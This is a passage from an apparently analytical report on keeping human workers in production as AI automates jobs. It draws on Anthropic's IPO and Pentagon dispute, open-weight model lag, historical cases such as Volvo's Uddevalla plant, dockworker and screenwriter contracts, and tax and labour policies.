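Investors can also respond without voting. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty could lead some of them to discount the stock. If a company wants to raise $10 billion and its shares sell for $90 instead of $100, it has to issue about 111 million shares instead of 100 million. The extra shares dilute the existing owners' stakes, and this happens again each time the company sells stock at a discount.

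Anthropic can afford some restraint. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. If its costs had stayed the same, it could have forgone about that much revenue before making an adjusted operating loss. Its cash reserves could cover losses for a while, but it has also committed to enormous purchases of computing.

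Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own, and that most measures to slow it must apply to the whole industry. Anthropic has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since its founding. If it won't slow down alone because of those dangers, it seems unlikely to do so to protect jobs.

There is little precedent for a public benefit corporation as large as Anthropic. ABC News names Warby Parker (spectacles), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software) among the few that are publicly listed, all of them far smaller. Its report quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. This money could support people who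 lose their jobs, but it wouldn't give them a role in production.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US government has already penalised Anthropic for seeking a different kind of restriction. In 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products.

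*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. A federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation in August, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

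Anthropic shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing. One of its two restrictions would have preserved a human role by requiring a person to decide whom to kill. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended that restriction largely by arguing that present models were not reliable enough, an argument that no longer applies once models are reliable. Thinking Machines Lab limits its own pledge in the same way.

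Holding back from automating jobs would be harder to sustain than Anthropic's refusal of two uses by one customer, because automation is a large part of what businesses buy from it. Uses that eliminate jobs are also harder to identify. Anthropic could describe the two uses it refused in a sentence, but whether an agent that answers emails leads to anyone losing a job depends on what the employer does months later, which the employer may not know yet.

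Public opinion helped Anthropic as well. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps during the dispute. A developer that refused to automate office work might win similar admiration, but most of its admirers would pay $20 a month or nothing, and it would be turning away employers with large budgets.

It is also unclear what the refusal prevented. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, and said its contract included limits on the same uses. Anthropic may have helped to establish a norm if those limits hold, but otherwise it lost the business and changed little. The effect of such a refusal would be even harder to determine in a labour market with thousands of employers.

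The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Ordinary companies might also see a risk in a supplier that can switch off their AI agents on grounds of conscience. If a developer enforces its terms strictly, these customers have a reason to run an open-weight model, which the developer cannot switch off.

### How long a product can be held back

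If one developer withholds an agent, the most likely replacement is one from another leading developer, perhaps within days or weeks. If every leading developer withheld it, customers would have to wait for an open-weight model good enough to do the work. The time it takes open-weight models to catch up with leading models is therefore a rough guide to how long the group could keep such an agent off the market.

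Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a general index of model ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

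The lag depends on when it is measured relative to new releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day afterwards. Other major open-weight releases have arrived between 71 and 175 days behind. Trends in the lag are a poor basis for forecasts. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated that the gap would close on a date when Raschka in fact measured it at 93 days.

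Other measures mostly give longer lags. On the Epoch AI capabilities index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open models of the same date can. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, so the private results may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

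In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) stresses that a lag shows how long ago someone else reached the same score. It doesn't measure how much worse a model is. Customers care whether the model is good enough for the job. Suppose a withheld agent needs a model that scores 337. Customers could have built it on an open-weight model 64 days after the first proprietary model reached that level. If it needs 350, no open-weight model will do yet. If it needs only 300, customers can already build it, and withholding it achieves nothing.

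Much of the work most exposed to automation may be in that last group. Mozilla found that either an open or a closed model would do for tasks of under eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, such as routine back-office work. Open models are also often cheaper, so a developer's restraint is likely to do the least to protect the workers most exposed to automation.

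To turn a model into a finished product, someone has to connect it to the customer's records, test it on real cases, make it secure and take responsibility for its mistakes. If that takes six months, a customer who starts when Kimi comes out will have a finished product eight months after the first proprietary model reached the same level. But a company that has already built a product on an older model may need only a few days to switch to the new one. General benchmarks can't distinguish these cases. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects that a single number hides which abilities open models have caught up on.

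A three-month delay lets a worker paid $22 an hour earn another $11,440 over 13 full-time weeks, and some people could use the time to find another job. But three months is very little compared with the slowdown that Beraja and Zorzi recommend, which adds six years to the first half of automation. Even if developers hold back every new generation of agents by three months, workers never gain more than three months, because each generation arrives only three months late.

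Withholding an agent costs a developer the most revenue while nobody else supplies one, because the developer could charge far more for it then than after rivals catch up. By the time withholding it costs little, customers can buy the agent from someone else.

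## Companies and unions that kept workers in the production process

Companies and unions were trying to keep people in production long before AI. Some of their arrangements lasted for decades, through recessions and changes of management, and no study of AI can yet cover a period that long. A manufacturer has more control than an AI developer over whether people keep their roles, because it decides how its own factory works. A union can sometimes make one decision that covers every employer in an industry.

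### Volvo's plants without an assembly line

Swedish car makers had trouble finding workers in the 1970s and 1980s. Unemployment was mostly below 3 percent and pay differed little between employers, so people who disliked assembly-line work could easily leave it. In 1974 Volvo opened a plant in Kalmar where cars moved between about 20 teams on automatic carriers. In 1989 it opened another in Uddevalla with no assembly line. There, 48 teams of seven to ten people built complete cars. Each worker did about two hours of work before repeating anything, whereas the cycle on a conventional line was often a minute or two.

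Managers, engineers, union representatives and researchers designed the Uddevalla plant together. According to *Enriching Production* (Sandberg, 1995), they originally planned for about 700 people to each do two minutes' work on every car. *Technological Change and Its Institutional Constraints* (Hancké, 1993) reports that the group assumed nobody could remember more than 20 minutes of assembly work, until one engineer took a car apart and rearranged the pieces to show that it was not so complicated. After that, they could imagine a small team building a whole car.

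Workers trained for 16 months. The plant had almost no robots and cost about a billion kronor, less than half as much as an assembly line Citroën was then adding to its factory in Rennes.

Pehr Gyllenhammar, who ran Volvo, said later that it should not be "so damned boring to assemble a car", but the company also hoped that better work would attract and keep staff. It aimed to improve jobs rather than add more of them, and each car would take fewer hours of work if the teams met their targets.

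### The dispute over Uddevalla's productivity

James Womack, who co-wrote a bestseller on "lean production" that helped make Toyota's methods famous, said that Uddevalla was not "in the ballpark". Whether he was right depends on what Uddevalla is compared with.

| | Uddevalla | Volvo's Gothenburg plant | European luxury cars | Japanese luxury cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car, Volvo's count, October 1992 | 38.8 | 42 | | |
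| Hours per car, adjusted for comparison | 25.9 | | 30.8 | 9.1 |
| Faults per 100 cars, 1992 | 124 | 144 | 158 (all European cars) | 46 (Lexus LS400) |

The adjusted hours come from the management researchers Paul Adler and Robert Cole, who argue against Uddevalla in Sandberg's collection. The hours exclude welding, painting and office work, and the figures for other makers date from 1989. Uddevalla used slightly less labour than Volvo's main plant and built cars with fewer faults, but the Japanese plants needed only about a third as much labour.

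Christian Berggren, who evaluated the plants in 1993, thought this comparison unfair because Volvo's cars were harder to assemble than most and Uddevalla was running at half its capacity. Its time per car, not counting office staff, had also fallen from 59 hours in late 1990 to 36 in October 1992. Adler and Cole replied that people learn fast when their plant is in danger. They doubted that the improvement would last, because each team worked in its own way and had no reliable means of passing on what it learned. Even if Uddevalla had met its 1993 target, its adjusted time would have been 17.1 hours, nearly twice the Japanese figure.

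Uddevalla's biggest commercial advantage, which hours per car do not measure, was building to order. By November 1992, it was building 70 percent of its cars to a customer's order, compared with 35 percent in Gothenburg, and had halved the wait to a month. Dealers usually had to take 3,000 to 4,000 kronor off the price of cars not built to order.

Uddevalla's benefit to workers is less certain than the plant's reputation suggests. In a 1992 survey, its workers were about as satisfied as assembly-line workers in Gothenburg. In 1990, about 22 percent of Uddevalla's workers were absent on an average day, including those on long-term sick leave, although Swedish sick pay was generous. Managers attributed the survey result to workers' high expectations, which may be true but is hard to test.

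### Why Volvo closed the plants

Volvo's sales of large cars fell from 280,000 in 1989 to 200,000 in 1992, while its plants in Gothenburg and Ghent could make 300,000 between them. The company was losing money and had to cut capacity. Kalmar and Uddevalla were small and had no body or paint shops, so they were obvious candidates for closure. Volvo closed Uddevalla in 1993 and Kalmar in 1994. Its managers emphasised that the plants had not failed competitively, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*.

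Volvo expected to save 350 million kronor a year. Berggren objected that 100 million of this was only an accounting change, and Uddevalla's representatives estimated that closing their plant would save 50 million. Even the full 350 million comes to only 1,750 kronor per car, and Hancké estimates that Volvo was then losing about 10,000 kronor per car.

Hancké argues that Volvo closed Uddevalla for political reasons. Renault, Volvo's partner, was adopting Japanese methods and pressing Volvo to cut capacity. Employment in Gothenburg had fallen from 10,000 to 5,500 since 1988, and the union there sided with managers who wanted to close the smaller plants. The employees' representatives on Volvo's board voted for the closures. Uddevalla also had few natural defenders, because its teams largely ran themselves, which left engineers and managers elsewhere with little to gain from spreading the method.

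The two explanations are compatible, since falling sales can explain why Volvo closed plants and politics can help explain which ones it chose. Kalmar's closure is the best evidence that productivity did not determine the choice. Berggren estimates that Kalmar needed five hours less than Gothenburg to assemble the same model, and its cars had 54 faults per 100 compared with Gothenburg's 90.

The Volvo case doesn't fit the selection argument very well, because no cheaper rival drove out the team method. Competition did harm Volvo, but mainly because its cars were old. The company had taken ten years to develop a new model, which Uddevalla never built. Meanwhile, Swedish unemployment had risen sharply, so Volvo no longer needed attractive jobs to find workers. A developer that preserves human roles because doing so is good for business may likewise lose that reason in the next recession.

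Volvo later reopened Uddevalla with a partner to build coupés and convertibles, and at first intended to use the team method again. By 2007, however, cars were again moving through the plant in a flow. The plant closed for good in 2013, and Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Corporation ceases the production in the Uddevalla plant in 2013* gives low volumes as the reason.

### Numerical control and record-playback

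After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape produced copies. With numerical control, someone in an office wrote numerical instructions for the machine to follow, which let managers move much of the skilled work off the shop floor.

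Numerical control won out over record-playback, and the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it because it weakened the machinists. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble recounts that General Electric had its largest strike in 1946 and that its managers saw record-playback as defective because it still required machinists. Numerical control was first supported by the US Air Force, not by cost-conscious manufacturers. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms.

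A specialist in numerical control objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument "just does not work" for the machine-tool industry. Another objection is that aircraft makers needed parts with complicated curves that a machinist could not cut accurately by hand, so there were no accurate movements to record. A machinist may also have to record a whole part again to make a change that a programmer can make by editing one number.

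Noble's history is good evidence that a rich customer can determine which technology gets developed. It is weaker evidence that record-playback would have prevailed without that customer, because the Air Force had a real use for numerical control. Managers could want the technology both to make better aircraft wings and to reduce machinists' power.

Later events also weaken the idea that the choice of technology decided what happened to machinists, because numerical control could eliminate their skilled role or preserve it, depending on how the customer firm organised the work. In Norway, where the law gave workers a say in new technology, machinists at the Kongsberg arms factory edited the programs themselves. When microprocessors made numerical control cheap in the 1970s, small workshops bought it too, and many had machinists write programs at the machine.

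### Print workers who designed their own software

Scandinavian unions had helped workers bargain over computers since the early 1970s, but usually after employers had chosen the system, when it was too late to change much. In 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union tried to get involved earlier. In a project called UTOPIA, print workers joined computer scientists and social researchers from Sweden and Denmark to design software for laying out newspaper pages.

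Suitable computers were rare and expensive, so they built mock-ups from plywood, cardboard and paper. An empty box stood in for a laser printer. The print workers acted out their jobs with these props and changed whatever got in the way. This let them contribute knowledge they would have struggled to put into a written specification.

Liber, a Swedish state-owned publishing company, drew on this work for a system called TIPS, and the newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested part of it. TIPS never succeeded commercially. By the time UTOPIA ended in 1985, people could buy page-layout software for an ordinary personal computer, and journalists and designers could soon do much of the print workers' job themselves.

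UTOPIA's methods had a lasting influence on software design, but they did not save the print workers' jobs. Although the union had helped design a tool that suited its members' skills, it had no control over which tool newspapers bought or who operated it. An AI developer that consults nurses or paralegals about a product that assists them may well build a better one, but the workers' employers can still buy a different product.

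### Toyota's manual workshops

Toyota has kept some skilled manual work because it makes automation better. In the early 2010s it set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people made parts by hand that machines could already make. At its Honsha plant, workers hammered hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, told Bloomberg in 2014 that people who only feed parts to a machine never learn enough to improve it.

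Toyota then applied what these workers learned to the automated lines. It cut material waste in crankshaft production at Honsha by about 10 percent, and the line became 96 percent shorter than three decades earlier. Competition does not threaten this kind of human role, because a rival that abolished it would have more waste. Kawai started on the shop floor and later became an executive vice president.

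The figures come from Toyota, and nobody compared Honsha with a similar plant that had no manual workshop. Most of the shortening must have happened before the workshops opened. 100 workspaces are very few for a company with hundreds of thousands of employees. Toyota kept people in the role of improving the machines, but each improvement may reduce the number of people needed to run them.

Assembly workers also contributed at NUMMI, the California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors. They timed their own jobs with stopwatches, and in 1991 they made more than 10,000 suggestions, of which the plant adopted over 80 percent. Adler and Cole considered NUMMI more productive than Volvo's Uddevalla plant but thought Uddevalla would have been nicer to work at, because a job at NUMMI repeated every minute. Keeping people in production paid for itself at NUMMI, but their work was narrower than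 what Volvo had offered. NUMMI's productivity also did not guarantee its survival. General Motors pulled out during its bankruptcy in 2009, and production ended in 2010.

The comparison with AI is closest where workers still have knowledge that the model lacks. Toyota's machines did not study the crankshaft makers and work out improvements, so people had to. AI agents already run experiments and propose changes, so a software company may need fewer people for this work than Toyota did.

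### The West Coast docks in 1960

When an agreement covers all the employers in an industry, none of them loses business to another by paying to keep workers.

In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up rules that had fixed the size of work gangs and made dockers handle some cargo twice. In return, shipping and stevedoring companies along the whole coast put $29 million into a fund over about five and a half years. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed the earnings of fully registered dockers if machines reduced their work. Employers also promised not to lay these men off.

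Bridges thought machines would come anyway and wanted dockers to get a share of the savings. The union was not trying to preserve its members' roles forever. Trade grew so much that employers never had to pay the earnings guarantee. The economist Paul Hartman found that employers saved far more than they had paid into the fund.

The agreement gave no such guarantee to the lower-ranked dockers who took whatever work was left over, or to young people who might have become dockers later. Many of Anthropic's customers now make a similar choice without any agreement, keeping their current staff and hiring fewer new people.

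The agreement also applied only to the docks. As containers spread, companies could pack and unpack them at inland warehouses with cheaper labour. The dispute over this work was one cause of a strike that began in 1971 and stopped work at West Coast ports for more than four months in all.

In 2008 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted the employers' right to automate terminals, and operators have since automated some in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A study commissioned by employers found that dockworkers' hours grew faster at the automated terminals than elsewhere, while a study commissioned by the union found that automation had eliminated hundreds of jobs a year. Both findings can be true if the automated terminals attracted more cargo but needed fewer people for each container.

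### The East Coast port contract

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), made shipping companies pay for using containers. In 1960 an arbitration panel ordered them to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that workers from outside the union packed or unpacked away from the pier. Dockers still receive this money under the current *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group.

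The payment resembles a low tax on automation. Later additions had raised the charges to $5.10 a ton by 2015, or $102 on a container with 20 tons of cargo. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, that would pay one docker for less than two hours. The payment hardly discourages anyone from using containers, but it has given dockers part of the savings for more than 60 years, mostly as annual payments and health insurance.

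The current contract also restricts automation directly. It followed a three-day strike in October 2024 and runs until September 2030. According to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, it covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports. Fortune (2025) reports that top pay rises from $39 to $63 an hour and that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the deal.

The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers can introduce other technology, but only after negotiating over staffing. If local talks fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The contract's time limits allow about seven months for this process, plus the hearing itself, so the union can delay most new technology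 but has no permanent veto. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may refuse to work if the operator won't admit the violation.

New cranes for stacking containers must each have at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If a terminal has 20 of these cranes and one person could safely supervise four, the rule requires 20 operators instead of five, which costs an extra $810 an hour at the top rate. If each crane moves 15 containers an hour, that comes to $2.70 a container.

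Shipping a container across an ocean often costs thousands of dollars, so customers would barely notice the extra labour cost. Alfred Marshall argued in the nineteenth century that workers can more easily hold out for higher pay when their wages are a small part of the final price. The dockers also benefit from geography, because cargo for New York has to land somewhere and their contract covers ports from Maine to Texas. The support-centre workers in the earlier example would find it much harder to win similar terms, because labour made up most of the cost of a case and their employer could switch to an agent running in any data centre.

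The published contract requires agreement on staffing and sets minimum staffing levels for some cranes, but it does not guarantee a specific number of jobs and can't make shipping companies send more cargo. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that ports would gain more leeway to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did.

### The screenwriters' AI terms

Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. The rules work mainly through credit and pay, although the union's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*, published by WGA East, states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which sounds like a ban on machine-written scripts.

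According to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI cannot count as a writer, so its output is not literary material. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script to improve, it must treat the writer as the first author and cannot pay only the lower rewrite fee. The studio must also disclose that the material came from AI. A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require it.

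These rules remove much of what a studio would save by replacing a writer's first draft with an AI draft, so studios have less reason to do so. They don't stop writers from using AI to work faster, and a studio could respond by hiring fewer writers.

The current four-year contract took effect in May 2026. Writers approved it with 90 percent of the vote, after negotiations that the Associated Press (2026) called surprisingly quick. The contract keeps all the 2023 protections and also requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract does not guarantee that writers will be paid.

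WGA West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* describes a provision that preserves human roles more directly by requiring some television productions to employ two writers during filming, in addition to the showrunner (the writer who runs the series). The new contract extends this rule to more shows. The summary also reports that the industry has shrunk and writers have fewer jobs, though the union does not blame AI for this. A staffing minimum helps only on shows that get made, so it is hard to tell how much work the AI terms have saved.

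### Rivals outside the agreement

Covering all the main employers at once seems to have helped. No port operator on the East Coast can undercut its local rivals by opening a fully automated terminal, and no studio that signed the writers' contract can save money by paying only for rewrites of AI drafts. Each union could also stop most of its industry's work at once, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from treating rivals equally and how much from the threat of a strike. The Volvo workers' union also had many members, but it was divided over which plant to save.

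| Agreement | Effect on human roles | Competition from outside |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Paid dockers to accept machines and promised registered men no layoffs | Inland warehouses took over packing work |
| East Coast docks, 2024 to 2030 | Bans full automation and sets minimum staffing for some cranes | Charges made some carriers uncompetitive on Caribbean routes |
| Screenwriters, 2023 and 2026 | Reduces the saving from AI-written drafts | Foreign and online producers need not sign |

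The Caribbean routes provide the clearest evidence of how outside competition matters. The union and employers recognised that the $5.10 charge was making it harder for carriers that used ILA workers to compete there. From 2015 they cut it by 89 percent, to 55 cents a ton, at several southern ports. They kept the full charge on most other routes, where customers had few alternatives.

An agreement among the leading American AI developers would leave out Chinese developers and anyone running an open-weight model. It might also be illegal, because American antitrust law's exemption for collective bargaining between unions and employers does not cover competitors that agree to withhold a product.

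These histories are a poor sample for estimating how often restraint succeeds. People still write about Uddevalla because it was unusual, and they write far less about ordinary factories that tried teams for a year and stopped. Researchers could compare Uddevalla with another Volvo plant making the same cars, but they have no identical docks without a union to compare with those on the East Coast. The recent agreements are also too new to have been through a long slump.

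Most of these employers used technology rather than selling it. Volvo's customers bought cars and did not have to organise their own work around teams. The port contract restricts terminal operators, but crane manufacturers can still sell automated equipment to ports in Europe and Asia. Record-playback and TIPS are closer to an assisted AI product, because their sellers had to persuade other firms to buy them. Both failed in the market.

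The port contract contains one condition that a seller of AI might copy. A shipping company may sell its chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers by road, only to a buyer who agrees to keep using ILA workers to maintain them until September 2030. That buyer must impose the same condition on any later buyer. A developer could license a model only to firms that agreed to keep people in certain roles. But the developer would have no comparable way to see who does the work in its customers' offices, whereas union members inspect chassis at the port and can see who has been repairing them.

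## Governments, prices and laws that redirected technology

A tax or a law can cover every employer in a country, not only those that sign a union contract. Governments have sometimes redirected technology deliberately, as with solar power, and sometimes by accident, when they changed how many workers employers could hire. The accidental cases provide some of the best evidence, because economists can compare places or firms affected by the change with others that weren't.

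### The end of the Bracero programme

The Bracero programme, which began in 1942, let Mexicans take seasonal jobs in the United States, mostly on farms. It grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it in December 1964 to raise American farm workers' wages and employment.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archival records to compare states that relied heavily on braceros with states that used none. When the bracero programme ended, the most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, yet farm wages and employment followed much the same course in both groups. The Secretary of Labor at the time credited the policy with raising wages in 1965, but wages also rose in dozens of states it didn't affect. Clemens and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit to American workers,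 but they can rule out the larger one their model predicts if farmers had kept growing the same crops in the same way.

Farmers changed their crops and bought machines instead. Researchers at the University of California had spent years developing a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. Few growers used the machine in 1964, but by the end of the decade machines picked nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning and sauce.

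The shortage also changed what people invented. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, assigned 2,563 American harvesting patents to 16 crops by searching their text. Foreign workers had done 55 percent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 percent on tobacco. After the programme ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labour was associated with 3.3 percent more patents for that crop. A crop whose share of foreign labour had been 16 points higher than another's therefore gained about 70 percent more patents. The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least 15. Some of the inventions were probably almost ready when the programme ended, but that can't explain why the effect lasted so long.

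San studied only sixteen crops, but got similar results when using distance from Mexico to predict which crops relied on foreign workers. The effect was stronger for tasks that needed a lot of labour. Land values fell in the counties that had used the most braceros, so farmers seem to have lost money despite the new machines. Making labour scarce encouraged automation, but neither employers nor the remaining workers clearly gained from it.

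### Higher wages and older workers

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether higher wages have the same effect. A Japanese company that makes packing machines cares about wages wherever it sells the machines, so the researchers estimated each company's markets from the countries where it had previously patented machinery. This let them compare companies from the same country whose customers faced different wage changes. Their data cover 3,236 companies from 1997 to 2011 and wages in 41 countries.

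When low-skill wages rose by 1 percent, companies filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Their filings for other machinery hardly changed, so the wage rise seems to have altered the direction of their research and not just the amount. Higher minimum wages had a similar effect.

Cheaper labour had the opposite effect. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms cut long-term unemployment benefits, deregulated temporary work and reduced the cost of employing low-paid people. Hémous and colleagues looked only at foreign machine makers, which the reforms affected mainly through their German customers. A company with a tenth of its market in Germany increased its automation patents by 27 percent less between 2005 and 2010 than one with no German market. The gap began to close after 2010, perhaps because of the financial crisis. The reforms may have preserved some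 human roles, though partly by lowering the cost of employing people in them.

Ageing can also cause a shortage of workers, because people under 55 do most manual production work. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries by how fast the ratio of workers over 55 to younger workers had risen. A rise of ten percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three per thousand between 1993 and 2014. Ageing explained about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

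Countries that age quickly differ in other ways, but two results strengthen the case that ageing led them to automate. Estimates based on past birth rates, which robots can't have influenced, were similar. Ageing was also associated with more automatic machine tools but not more manual machine tools or computers, so these countries weren't simply buying more equipment of every kind. They also exported more automation technology, so a labour shortage in Germany or Japan can lead to automation in countries with plenty of workers.

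These findings count against rules that protect workers by making them more expensive to employ. If a country that makes up a tenth of a machine maker's market raises labour costs by 10 percent, the company's average customer pays about 1 percent more for labour, so the company might file 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. The direct effect on invention is small because one country is a small part of the market. But employers in that country face the full 10 percent increase, and they can buy machines invented anywhere.

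The evidence mostly concerns factories and farms. In Hémous and colleagues' data, higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation, presumably because the machines needed skilled people to run them. AI can do some of the skilled work, so high pay for programmers or lawyers may well encourage automation. AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers have called for studies of this question.

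### Raising the price of the alternative

A government can encourage a technology by making its rival more expensive to use. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracked car industry patents in 80 countries over several decades. Companies whose markets had higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less petrol and diesel engine technology. Hémous and colleagues put the elasticities in that study between 0.5 and 3, so a 10 percent rise in fuel prices changed patenting by roughly 5 to 30 percent.

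Companies also tended to stick with technologies they had already patented. A small or brief price increase may therefore have little effect on a company with a long history of making engines.

A fuel tax raises the cost of the technology that the government wants people to abandon. A rule that makes workers more expensive does the reverse, since it raises the cost of what the government wants employers to keep. The support-centre example shows the difference. An assisted worker costs $6 a case, and an agent costs $1 plus the cost of its extra errors:

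| Policy | Assisted worker, per case | Agent, if an error costs $20 | Error cost at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $2.00 | $100 |
| Labour costs 10 percent more | $6.55 | $2.00 | $111 |
| Labour costs 10 percent less | $5.45 | $2.00 | $89 |
| $1 tax on each case an agent settles | $6.00 | $3.00 | $80 |

The worker is the better choice only when an error costs more than the amount in the last column. The tax protects more work than cheaper labour does, but it has to double the agent's price to do so, and the agent is still clearly the better choice where errors cost little. Drivers would have to fill up in another country to avoid a fuel tax, but a company could avoid a tax on AI agents by moving its customer service to a country without one, unless the tax applied wherever the customer lived.

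### Who paid for solar power

Solar power is a clear example of a technology that governments supported until it became cheaper than its rivals. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The American space programme bought early cells despite their very high price, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. Germany then created a much bigger market by requiring grid companies, from 2000, to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years. The first installations received about 50 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, many times the price of ordinary electricity.

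German electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge that peaked at 6.88 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2017 and raised about €24 billion that year. A household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about €240. Germany largely exempted factories that used a lot of power, because it feared they would lose sales to foreign competitors or move abroad. The government abolished the surcharge in 2022 and took over the cost, and it will keep paying for some existing panels into the 2040s.

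The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent between 2009 and 2020. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Panels have become about 20 percent cheaper each time total production has doubled. At that rate, a 90 percent fall takes about ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in total production. Few private companies could afford to sell at a loss for that long, and German solar manufacturers did not benefit in the long run. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and Chinese companies took most of the market.

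This success would be hard to repeat with AI products that assist workers. Most of the cost of solar power is equipment, and it needs no fuel, so cheaper panels lead almost directly to cheaper electricity. In the support-centre example, the assistant costs $0.50 a case and the worker's time costs $5.50, so an assisted case would still cost $5.55 if the software became 90 percent cheaper. If the same research also made the agent 90 percent cheaper, its price would fall from $1 to $0.10. The error cost at which the two options are equally expensive would then rise from $100 to about $109, making the worker slightly harder to justify.

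Solar power beat coal by removing the need for fuel, but a product that assists a worker still needs the worker. Such a product could still become cheaper than an agent if it made the worker much faster, but then each customer would need far fewer workers. Assistive products have a better chance where quality matters more than cost. A subsidy could pay for experiments that show developers how people and AI work best together. In climate economics, temporary support works when the supported technology eventually attracts research of its own. Germany also required every grid company to buy solar power, and no AI developer can impose a requirement like that.

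### American taxes on labour and equipment

The effective American tax on labour is 25.5 percent, about five times the tax on equipment and software. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that a 2017 tax reform had widened the gap by cutting the tax on equipment and software from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. In their model of the whole economy, the best mix of the two taxes would raise employment by 4 percent and labour's share of income by 0.8 of a percentage point. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how readily employers replace workers.

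Congress has since favoured equipment even more. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it, but the provision was being phased out, and by 2024 they could deduct only 60 percent early. A law passed in July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction. It also let companies immediately deduct what they spend on research in the United States, including software development.

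This helps AI developers and data centre owners more directly than it helps their customers. A support centre that rents an agent could always deduct the fee at once, just as it deducts wages. Replacing a worker does save it payroll tax, which the employer and the worker each pay at 7.65 percent of most wages.

Cutting taxes on labour would encourage employers to hire people for work that they consider worth paying for, so it wouldn't create jobs in which people only have to be present. It would also make local workers more competitive with foreign ones. But the effect on automation may be modest. Suppose taxes made up 25.5 percent of the support worker's cost, the government abolished them all, and the employer kept the whole saving. An assisted case would then cost $4.60 instead of $6, and the worker would be worth employing wherever an error cost more than $72. The agent would still be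 much cheaper for routine cases.

The government would also have to replace the lost tax revenue. Income and payroll taxes raise more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Higher taxes on capital could make up some of the loss, but companies can build data centres in other countries and sell the same AI services to American customers.

### German works councils

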